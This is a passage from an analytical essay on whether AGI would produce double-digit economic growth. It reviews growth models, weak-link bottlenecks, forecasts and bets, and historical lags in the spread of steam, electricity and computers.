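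Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, add that the AI workforce could expand very quickly, and that automating a lot of work quickly would itself cause a burst of growth. They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. They think explosive growth is plausible but don't claim high confidence in it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* treats both Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's paper as useful thought experiments with a limited method. That seems fair, because once an equation lets capital do all of labour's work, very fast growth needs only a few more assumptions. The hard question is whether capital could do all of that work.

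Epoch AI built a simulation, described in *GATE* (2025), of how computing power leads to better AI, how AI takes over tasks, and how the economy invests and grows as a result. According to Epoch's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year at around 50% to 70%. The size of the effect surprised Epoch's own researchers. If the model is right, growth could pass 10% well before AI can do most work.

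However, a July 2026 Epoch report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could delay runaway growth even after AI has taken over research and development. A million AI researchers can't necessarily do in a day what one does in a million days, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a far smaller number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and he expected firms to find it worthwhile to use it for about 23% of those within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks. The average saving in total costs on them was about 14.4%, so the calculation is:

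*0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066*

On Acemoglu's figures, total factor productivity would therefore rise by about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of those figures and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, as Jones and Tonetti report. That is roughly ten times as much, but still far below 10%.

These estimates are for the AI of the early 2020s, so we can't infer much about AGI from them. The same multiplication gives a much larger gain for a much better system. If AI could do half of all tasks, firms used it for 80% of those, and it saved 70% of the cost, the gain would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 28%. Over ten years, that is about 2.5% a year on top of other growth. But the method isn't well suited to changes this large, because it assumes that each task keeps the same share of total costs. As AI makes some tasks very cheap,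 the others become a larger share.

### Why slow work matters more over time

Suppose 100 workers make chairs and look after children. Making a chair takes one worker a day, and so does providing a day of care. Families want one day of care for every chair, so 50 people make chairs and 50 look after children. Then a machine makes the chair makers ten times as productive. About nine people can now make 91 chairs a day, which leaves 91 to provide care, so output rises by only 82%. If making chairs took no labour, all 100 workers would look after children. Output would be double its original level, and better chair-making machines couldn't raise it further.

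This is an example of Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. Work that improves slowly takes up a growing share of workers and spending, so it has more influence over total growth. Aghion and colleagues apply the idea to AI and warn that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth.

Real families could respond to cheap chairs by buying more chairs and less childcare. How much that helps depends on the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, the slow tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, limit output however cheap the other tasks become. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, but acknowledge that published estimates range from below one to above one.

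A slightly more general example shows how much this number matters. Take an economy in which labour is the only input and everything requires a large number of identical tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output is the harmonic mean of the amounts done of each task:

*1 ÷ total output = the average, over all tasks, of 1 ÷ the amount of that task*

At first, the amount of every task is 1, so total output is 1 too. Then AI makes a share *s* of the tasks free and unlimited. For those tasks, 1 divided by the amount is now zero. For the rest it is still 1, so the average across all tasks is 1 − *s*. Total output is 1 divided by that average, or 1/(1 − *s*).

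That assumes the displaced workers do nothing. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 1/(1 − *s*) times as many workers as before. The average falls to (1 − *s*)², and output rises to 1/(1 − *s*)².

A realistic value of *s* for a drop-in remote worker might be 0.46. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do entirely from home pay 46% of US wages. With 46% of tasks free, output rises to 1.85 times its old level if workers stay where they are, and to 3.4 times if they move.

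Spread over 15 years, that is growth of 4.2% a year in the first case and 8.6% in the second. Growth from this source then stops, because the free tasks can't get any cheaper and the other 54% still need people. If the change took ten years, the figures would be 6.4% and 13.1%. So the same AI, with the same final effect on output, could pass or fail the 10% test depending on how quickly firms adopted it and how easily office workers learned other jobs.

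If the economy also kept growing at 2% a year for unrelated reasons, total growth in the faster 15-year case would be almost 11% a year. But that may count some gains twice, because part of today's 2% already comes from automating office work. The example also ignores the cost of the computers and electricity AI needs, and anything AI might do for research.

The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. The table uses the same 46% of tasks and the same 15 years.

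| Elasticity | If workers stay | If workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times, or 1.8% a year | 2.4 times, or 6.0% a year |
| 0.5 | 1.85 times, or 4.2% a year | 3.4 times, or 8.6% a year |
| 0.75 | 6.4 times, or 13.1% a year | 11.8 times, or 17.9% a year |

### How long weak links could hold

Jones and Tonetti do a similar calculation for all cognitive work, which they take to be one third of GDP. If AI did that work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only 18%, assuming an elasticity of 0.3 and nobody changing jobs.

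The 18% figure is a one-off rise in the *level* of output, so it can't be compared directly with the Epoch AI result, in which automating 30% of tasks can bring growth above 20% a year. Epoch's figure is a growth rate at one moment. In the worked example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks, automating 30% of tasks roughly doubles output. If that happened over five years, growth would average about 15% a year. A large part of the dispute is therefore about how fast automation happens and what displaced workers do.

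The full model in Jones and Tonetti lets automation spread over time and lets it speed up research. They run it in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation across American business, growth creeps up from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income means the model has stopped being a guide to anything, but growth would presumably be very high by then.)

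In the slow version, the growth rate approaches 19% a year in the long run, but so slowly that people alive today would hardly notice. So even if AI will eventually bring double-digit growth, we could learn nothing about AI from the next fifty years of GDP figures.

In this model, growth depends heavily on whether AI can do the last few tasks. If AI eventually does everything, growth explodes. If people must always do a small fixed share, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at that work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples include running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that faster growth requires AI to automate the vast majority of weak links, so most of the gains come late.

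One reason to be careful with these results is that Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence depends on how many tasks machines have taken over since 1950, which nobody recorded. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each became automated, which they call a "heroic measurement". In their main results, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business. Halving the estimated automation rate lowers that minimum to 0.1 points.

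Software provides more direct evidence of weak links. In the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, releases rose by only 30%, far less than coding did. That is about what the theory would predict at the study's estimated elasticity of 0.25. If coding were half the cost of a release (a guess) and became free, that elasticity would give 26% more releases, assuming the amount of other work stayed the same. But a bottleneck is harder to avoid within one team than across a whole economy. A team can't release a program that doesn't work, while a family can eat at home if restaurants become too expensive.

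The elasticity may also rise with time. An insurer with too few surveyors can't do much this month, but in five years it could let customers send photographs or stop offering policies that require a visit. Studies covering short periods will miss most of these adjustments.

### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas doubt that double-digit growth is coming soon, but they don't dispute the theory. They write that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce an explosion with innocent-looking numbers. Their objection is that such models need five things to be true at once:

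1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on the things AI produces, instead of on things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys all the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively.

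The list is a good guide to what could go wrong. If the five assumptions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. The first and fifth would tend to be true together, though, because an AI that could run a research laboratory would probably also speed up automation elsewhere.

Optimists mostly dispute the first assumption. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Charles Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise traces most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. If AI soon designs capable robots, electricians and kindergarten teachers may not remain weak links for long. This is possible, but progress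 in writing software is only indirect evidence that such robots are coming soon.

The second assumption again concerns Baumol's cost disease. Once AI has made legal advice and accounting nearly free, people may spend most of their money on nurses, live music and houses near the sea. Optimists can answer that people will accept machine substitutes for more of these things as machines improve. But the supply of coastline is fixed, and some people will pay extra for a nurse because she is human.

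The third assumption concerns an old worry. The writer Martin Ford, quoted in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, argued that an economy based on mass-market production must decline once automation goes far enough, because the workers who lose their incomes are also the customers. But the income from the machines goes to their owners, who can spend or invest it. In the most extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, total income from work in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because labour gets 45% of the economy instead of 60%, but the economy is about a third larger. However, their model doesn't allow a fall in spending to cause further falls, so it can't rule out the slump Ford feared.

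Weak links make the fourth assumption more important. Jones warns that they may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, since an attacker who breaks one essential link, such as the financial system, can disrupt everything that depends on it.

The fifth assumption looks stronger than it needs to be. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches growth of 15.4% in 2030 with almost no help from research. By then the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, because physical tasks still hold research back. So in this model, growth can pass 10% for a while, though not necessarily for decades, without explosive technological progress.

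Moll and Imas consider growth of 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they call the uncertainty enormous and say they aren't making a forecast.

Moll has bet money on this view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He will pay the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if America's real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The peak must be at least a year old. If this never happens, MacAskill will pay Moll $10,000. Three other people made similar bets on the same terms, bringing the total to $60,000 on fast growth and $240,000 against.

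The bet compares output with the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count, as it could under Nadella's benchmark. The terms also define the population as humans only, in case statisticians ever start including AI systems.

The bet is less informative about 10% growth, since Moll would win even if the economy grew at 12% every year. At odds of four to one, the bet looks worthwhile to MacAskill if he puts the chance of explosive growth by 2033 above 20%, and to Moll's side if they put it below 20%. Both sides could therefore think it probably won't happen. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, with a later deadline. Barnett wins if world output or energy use rises to more than 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043.

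### What forecasters expect

Heads of AI companies and their staff tend to forecast high growth. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner as saying growth could reach 30% or more in the decade ahead. They also quote Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, as advising people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but he may have meant a few doublings over the decade. Two doublings would require growth of about 15% a year.

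Elon Musk's forecasts of US economic growth have come down. In December 2025 he predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and said triple-digit growth was possible in about five years, according to NDTV Profit's *Triple-Digit US GDP Growth In 5 Years*. By September 2026 his guess for the following year was about 4%, "maybe even more", according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*.

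Economists and banks usually expect much less. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects predictions of how much AI will *add* to yearly growth. A 2023 estimate from Goldman Sachs was 1.5 percentage points, and one by the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek was 2.8. Added to growth of 2% a year, even the higher estimate gives less than 5%.

Korinek and colleagues don't attach probabilities to their three scenarios for 2030, but the assumptions behind them show what double-digit growth would require.

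| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI affects in practice | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | More than 100% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP above its path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Growth reaches 15.4% in the extreme scenario, where AI affects less than a third of all tasks and robots don't advance, so growth above 10% doesn't require AI that can do most work. But the result depends on how fast the change happens and how easily firms can add computers and other capital. GDP in that scenario is 21% above its path without AI if the supply of capital is tighter, and 43% above if it is unlimited. Charles Jones co-wrote this paper, the two about weak links and the 2017 one with Aghion, so the four aren't independent.

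People who quote the extreme scenario don't always explain this. In October 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic mentioned the scenario's figure of $44 trillion for American GDP in 2030 at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* correctly points out that the figure isn't a prediction, but says AI would perform almost all knowledge work in the scenario, while the paper says almost half.

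Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. When they ran the answers through the model, the median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, with half of the results between 3% and 10%.

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to testing Nadella's premise, because respondents were asked how fast the economy would grow if AI made rapid progress. Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 people with outstanding forecasting records and 401 members of the public. *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes the fastest of the survey's three scenarios as progress by 2030 towards something like AGI. Even in that scenario, the typical forecast was for growth of no more than 4% a year in every group except people from the AI industry. Under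 moderate progress, respondents expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth.

In April, Chivers (2026) reported in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that experts thought the fastest scenarios could bring growth not seen since the Second World War. This comparison must refer to the higher forecasts or to averages over many years, since the American economy grew by 4.7% in 1999.

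Few of these people have experience forecasting a break with the past, and their agreement may mostly reflect 150 years of steady growth. People in the AI industry have a different problem, because they have something to sell and work in the part of the economy AI is changing fastest. Still, the survey shows that a typical economist could see growth of 3.5% as consistent with the arrival of something like AGI.

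Nearly all of these forecasts are for the United States, but Nadella's benchmark was for the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it grew at 15% and the rest of the world at 3%, world growth would be only 6%.

### Would each definition imply 10%?

Suppose AI systems only just met OpenAI's Charter definition, by outperforming people at work that accounts for 51% of wages, and firms used them everywhere. In the worked example, output would grow by 4.9% a year over 15 years if workers stayed in the same work, and by almost exactly 10% if they moved to other work. So a system could meet the Charter definition with growth above or below Nadella's 10% benchmark. The definition also doesn't require AI to be cheaper than people, and a system that outperforms a lawyer but costs twice as much would add little to growth.

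High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour are far more demanding, because they cover every task or every occupation. If people kept only 5% of the work, perhaps because customers wanted a human, output in the worked example would rise 20-fold over 30 years, or 10.5% a year, even if nobody changed jobs. With an elasticity of 0.3, it would rise only 3.6-fold, or 4.4% a year.

| Definition | Would meeting it imply 10% growth? | Main reason |
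|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | No | The rest of the work could hold growth back, and the AI could be expensive |
| Nilsson's employment test | Only if AI passed for nearly all jobs | The result depends on the fraction of jobs |
| High-level machine intelligence | Probably, if firms used it | Few weak links would remain |
| Full automation of labour | Probably, if firms used it | Few weak links would remain |
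| Drop-in remote worker | No | Physical and in-person work would remain |
| Patel's version | No, but it is more likely | It includes the best researchers, who could speed up robotics |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No, but it is more likely | It also includes top researchers |
| Transformative AI | No | Britain's Industrial Revolution took place at growth of under 2% |

"If firms used it" is a big assumption, and the two rows marked "probably" also require machines that do physical work. Growth of 5% would be consistent with success for the systems that AI companies usually describe, which work through a computer.

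## How long do new technologies take to reach the statistics, and would AGI take as long?

The strict growth test also assumes that AGI would raise growth soon after it arrived. Steam, electricity and computers all took decades to raise national productivity by much. Economists use the term "diffusion lag" for the delay between a technology becoming able to do something and its wide, productive use. If AI has a similar lag, slow growth in the late 2020s is weak evidence about what AI can do. But people had to learn to use those earlier machines, whereas companies might take on an AI system that could do a whole job more as they would a new employee.

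### Computers and Solow's remark

In *We'd Better Watch Out*, a review of a book on American manufacturing, Solow (1987) wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." People now call this Solow's paradox.

The figures got more puzzling after he wrote. Computers' share of American firms' real equipment investment rose from almost nothing in 1975 to more than 27% in 1996, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Yet *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996. Between 1950 and 1972 it had grown by about 3.1% a year.

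One explanation is that computers were still a small part of the economy. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, lists this first among the common answers to Solow, and growth accounting shows how it works. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that between 1987 and 1993 the stock of computer hardware grew by 17% a year and software by 15%. But hardware earned only about 0.9% of national income and software 0.7%, so together they added about a quarter of a percentage point to yearly growth:

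*0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 ≈ 0.26*

Firms also had to learn how to use the machines. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, points out that once everyone had a personal computer, writing a business letter could involve company templates, file servers, backups and a call to the support desk. These chores could use up the time that the computer saved. David thinks personal computers did little at first for the productivity of whole teams, because firms gave them to individuals without changing how the teams worked.

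Productivity growth finally rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to nearly 3% over the following decade, then fell back. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), attributed about two thirds of the initial acceleration to information technology, counting both firms that used computers and firms that made them.

People who expect a lag often cite this episode, which shows that a useful technology can barely show up in the productivity figures for a long time. But when the gains came, they added only about one and a half percentage points to growth for about ten years. If AI follows the same path, we should expect a delay and then growth far below Nadella's 10%.

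### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In an earlier paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) compared computers with electricity. He pointed out that someone in 1900 could have made Solow's complaint about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. Thomas Edison had opened power stations in New York and London nearly twenty years before, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light.

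A steam-age factory had one large engine. It turned a long iron or steel shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts ran from it to shorter shafts and then to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. When the engine broke down, work could stop throughout the factory. The machines had to stand in rows along the shaft, whatever order the work required.

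At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. In the 1890s, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put its new motors in the basement beside the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. The mill got cheap power from a dam upriver but made cloth the same way as before.

The next step was "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft that drove one group of machines. Many firms added these motors to equipment they already had. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that it wasn't profitable to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked. Electricity from the regional utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after 1914.

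The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and its managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also change one department without stopping the others. A firm usually needed a new building to get all of these benefits, and many firms built one during the investment boom of the 1920s.

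| Year | Electric share of factory power | Factory output per hour (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Well under 0.5% | 87 |
| 1899 | About 5% | 100 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 128 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 220 |

Output per hour rose more in the ten years after 1919 than in the previous thirty. Output per unit of capital, which had halved since 1879, rose by about 50%.

Even this surge didn't bring growth in the whole economy close to 10% a year. David and Wright report that total factor productivity rose by 76% in manufacturing over the decade, or almost 6% a year, but by only 22% in the whole private economy, or about 2% a year. Productivity grew much more slowly on farms, for example, than in factories.

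### Was redesign really the cause of the delay?

Other things besides electricity changed after 1919. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and factory wages, adjusted for inflation, rose to 50% to 70% above their level a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which also raised productivity. In his 1990 paper, David could statistically link only about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity to the growth of motor capacity. The economist Richard Langlois goes further in a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), where he would give most of the credit to America's willingness to let new firms destroy old ones.

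*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) offers a more direct challenge. It compares American industries that needed a lot of power with those that needed little, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away. In counties with cheap hydropower, the industries that needed a lot of power had begun to pull ahead by 1900. By 1920, their productivity relative to the other industries had grown about 10% more than in counties without a plant. Factories near the plants also reorganised their work within about ten years.

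When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without accounting for location, they too found a long lag. They attribute it to electricity being uneconomical for most factories at first, because it was expensive and couldn't be transmitted far. Where it was economical, manufacturers adopted it and changed their methods quickly.

Manufacturers were slow partly because they had to redesign their factories, and partly because the technology wasn't yet good or cheap enough for them. This distinction matters for AI. People who blame slow growth on a lag usually mean the first cause. Citing the second comes close to admitting that the technology couldn't yet do the job at a reasonable price.

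Steam has a similar history. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) estimates that steam added no more than about 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, some 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. Crafts attributes much of this delay to the cost of steam power, which fell sharply only when engineers learned to use high-pressure steam.

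### Are lags getting shorter?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

The average includes many poor countries, so it is a weak guide to the United States. It matters more for Nadella's benchmark, which is about world growth. Even if American firms adopted AI within a few years, the world could still grow slowly because firms in Nigeria or Pakistan lacked reliable electricity. But anyone with a phone and an internet connection can already use a language model, and no previous technology had such a large network in place when it arrived.

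The three famous cases also seem to show lags getting shorter.

| Technology | Starting point | Clear effect on national productivity | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1830 | 60 years |
| Electricity in the United States | First power stations, early 1880s | 1920s | 40 years |
| Computers in the United States | First microprocessor, 1971 | After 1995 | 25 years |

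But this depends on the starting points. American firms could buy computers in the early 1950s, and measured from then, the lag was about 45 years, slightly longer than for electricity. The starting point for AI is also unclear. Hardly anyone would count from the 1950s, when researchers began working on it. AI has had only four years if we count from ChatGPT in 2022, and almost no time if we count from the systems of 2026.

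### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may be a fault in the measurements. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that a firm adopting a major new technology has to spend time on work such as retraining staff, redesigning procedures and cleaning up its data. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work, but mostly don't count the value it creates as output. Measured productivity therefore dips or stalls at first and rises later, in a shape like the letter J.

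A hypothetical firm produces $10 million of output a year. For two years, it moves 5% of its staff time from ordinary work to redesigning how it operates. If output falls in proportion, the firm produces $9.5 million a year with the same total hours. It also creates about $0.5 million worth of better procedures each year, valued at what the staff time would otherwise have produced. In the third year, everyone goes back to ordinary work and the new procedures raise output by 12%.

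| Year | Counted output | Uncounted redesign work | Total | Change in measured output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0m | None | $10.0m | – |
| First | $9.5m | $0.5m | $10.0m | −5% |
| Second | $9.5m | $0.5m | $10.0m | 0% |
| Third | $11.2m | None | $11.2m | +18% |

Anyone who looked only at the counted output would think the new technology had made the firm worse in the first year. They would then overestimate the improvement in the third year, because total output rose by only 12%.

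Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that, after counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, American total factor productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. That is a large correction to the level, but even if the gap had built up in only 20 years, it would have added about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year.

The J-curve also can't hide very fast growth for long. Suppose total output per hour, including redesign work, grew by 10% a year, while the official figures showed only 2%. The uncounted share of output would have to keep growing to cover the difference. In the simple example, where output is proportional to staff time, redesign would take up 31% of all working hours after five years (1 − (1.02 ÷ 1.10)⁵), which people would notice even without productivity statistics.

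So the J-curve could plausibly cause 3% growth to be measured as 2% for a few years, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the statistics would miss a boom.

There is some evidence of a J-curve for AI. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, cites a 2025 Census Bureau working paper as confirming the pattern among early industrial users. Messer, who runs an AI company, also says the firms he works with see improvements in weeks. He expects AI to show up in productivity after five to eight years, compared with 15 years for computers. His prediction deserves some suspicion because he sells the technology, but it is specific enough to check.

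### How many firms use AI?

About 18% of American firms were using AI in November 2025, according to the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, and about 22% were by July 2026. If the share kept rising at that rate, about half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031. Factories took about two decades to go from 5% to 50% electric power, so AI seems to be spreading faster. The comparison is rough, though, because the AI figure is a share of firms and the electricity figure is a share of horsepower.

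The Census figure could understate or overstate the use of AI. Most American firms are small, and a plumbing business with three employees counts as much as a bank with 100,000, so the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI is probably higher than 22%. But a firm can count as a user even if AI does very little of its work.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of firms said AI had had any effect on their earnings, the same share as a year earlier. One would expect the share to stay flat if firms weren't yet through the worst of the reorganisation, but also if the systems weren't good enough. Earnings may also fail to show the benefits of a useful technology, because competition can force firms to pass those benefits on to customers.

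These surveys show that firms are still early in adopting AI. The rest of the argument is about why, which the surveys don't show.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, give the fullest case for a long lag in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which both changed the world a great deal. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, making useful products, and the adoption and diffusion of those products. Methods can advance very fast while diffusion remains slow, because diffusion depends on how quickly people, organisations and institutions change.

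Safety is one limit on how fast a new technology spreads. A hospital can't try out a diagnostic system on patients as freely as a student tries out a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but in use missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a lot of false alarms. After a failure like that, a hospital has good reason to test the next system slowly, and regulators may require it to.

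Organisations also limit how fast new technologies spread. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the redesign of factories for electricity and, like Nadella, expect firms to need the same kind of redesign for AI. They also warn against judging diffusion by the number of users. In a 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are now old, but the distinction between how many people use AI and how much they use it still matters when reading the Census survey.

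The safety argument is convincing for hospitals, aircraft and power stations. It explains much less about an advertising agency, which needs nobody's approval to let an AI system write its client reports. If such an agency adopts AI slowly, the reason has to be organisational.

The sepsis example is also better evidence of missing ability than of a lag in adoption. The tool was hard to deploy because it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

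### Would a real substitute be hired like a person?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls most talk of a diffusion lag for AI "cope", a comforting excuse for ignoring how much the models still can't do.

Patel starts by pointing out that firms hire people all the time without redesigning the business around each one. He quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled and experienced immigrants join an economy immediately, and then says AGI could do whatever they do.

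Patel thinks AGI would be even easier to take on than a person:

- It could read all of a firm's documents and internal messages in minutes.
- It could pick up skills that the firm's other AI workers had already learned.
- It would carry less risk. An employer can't be sure how good a job applicant is, and a bad choice is expensive, but every copy of a proven AI system would be as good as the first.

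He concludes that firms would deploy such a system very quickly, and that they haven't because it doesn't exist.

The pace of ordinary hiring supports him. American employers make roughly five million hires a month, in a workforce of about 160 million. At that rate, the number of hires equals the number of jobs in less than three years. Many of these hires are in restaurants, shops and building work, where people change jobs often, so office jobs would take longer. Still, AI could spread quickly without employers dismissing anyone, if they stopped replacing people who left.

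Patel illustrates what is missing with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her job was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the reply missed the point, because the model would need training for the way her laboratory prepares slides, and then again for each new small task and each new laboratory. A new human assistant would learn all of it from a few corrections.

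If Patel is right, firms take a long time to adopt AI because the system can't adapt itself to their work, so each firm has to adapt it. This differs from the usual explanation for the lag, and it implies that a system that could adapt itself would remove the delay.

Patel expects this kind of learning on the job to improve gradually and reach human level in another five to ten years. He expects AGI within a decade or two, and thinks people underestimate how much it will change the world.

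His evidence from revenue has weakened. In December 2025 he wrote that AI companies' revenue was 10,000 times lower than it would be with AGI. By late 2026 the gap was still huge, but far smaller than that. But the rapid growth in sales shows that firms can buy AI quickly when they want it, which fits his view that AI's limited ability was holding back adoption.

### AI and a million extra workers

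Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject the comparison with new workers. They write that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they still expect it to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase they borrow from Milton Friedman's description of monetary policy.

They say that AI is different from adding a million new workers to the economy, and their list of assumptions behind explosive growth suggests several reasons. One is that many jobs are messy. An office manager might spend a morning on invoices, a broken door and an argument about holidays, and a new employee can deal with all three. An AI system that can deal only with the invoices doesn't replace the manager.

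Their assumptions about spending and demand also separate AI from new workers. Some customers will still want a person to do the work. New workers spend their wages on food, rent and haircuts, which creates work for others, while the income from AI goes to its owners. Although a firm can, as Patel argues, copy a trained model almost for free, every copy needs chips and electricity to run.

Patel could answer that he makes the same point about messy jobs. A system that can't deal with the broken door or the argument lacks some of the employee's abilities, so it isn't AGI by his definition, which requires completely automating 95% of knowledge work jobs. The other reasons are harder for him to dismiss because they would apply to a system of any ability. But they would limit the growth AI brings more than they would delay employers in starting to use it. The two sides could both be right if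 AGI spread through offices in a few years and growth rose to 5%.

Byrnes's example is also less clear-cut than it looks, because regulation slows down even perfect substitutes in some jobs but not others. A skilled surgeon who moves to the United States usually has to pass American exams and repeat years of hospital training before she can practise alone, even though she is as able as she was before the move, while a software engineer can start right away.

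Electrification suggests another difficulty for Patel. The motor in the Taftville basement was a drop-in replacement for a steam engine. The mill could install it fairly quickly because nothing else had to change, which also limited the gains. A drop-in remote worker might also spread quickly, with the bigger gains coming later, when firms stopped organizing work as they had before.

The comparison isn't exact, since power was a small part of a factory's costs, while wages are more than half of the costs of the economy as a whole. Replacing an engine saved some coal, but replacing a $60,000 employee with a $2,100 system would save the firm $57,900 even if the office otherwise ran as before.

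### Slow rollout or missing ability?

Growth statistics can stay flat either because a system is being rolled out slowly or because it isn't capable enough. The two cases should look different in places where adoption is easy.

New firms can help show whether slow adoption or a lack of ability is limiting AI's effect. An accountancy firm founded last year has no old software or established procedures to replace. If AI could do an accountant's whole job, the founder could take on thousands of clients with a handful of staff and charge far less than older rivals. Electrification was somewhat similar, in that the best new plants appeared first in growing industries that were putting up new buildings anyway. If new firms with free access to the best models still hire about as many accountants per client as old firms do, the better explanation is that AI can't yet do the whole job, at least where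 the law doesn't require a human signature.

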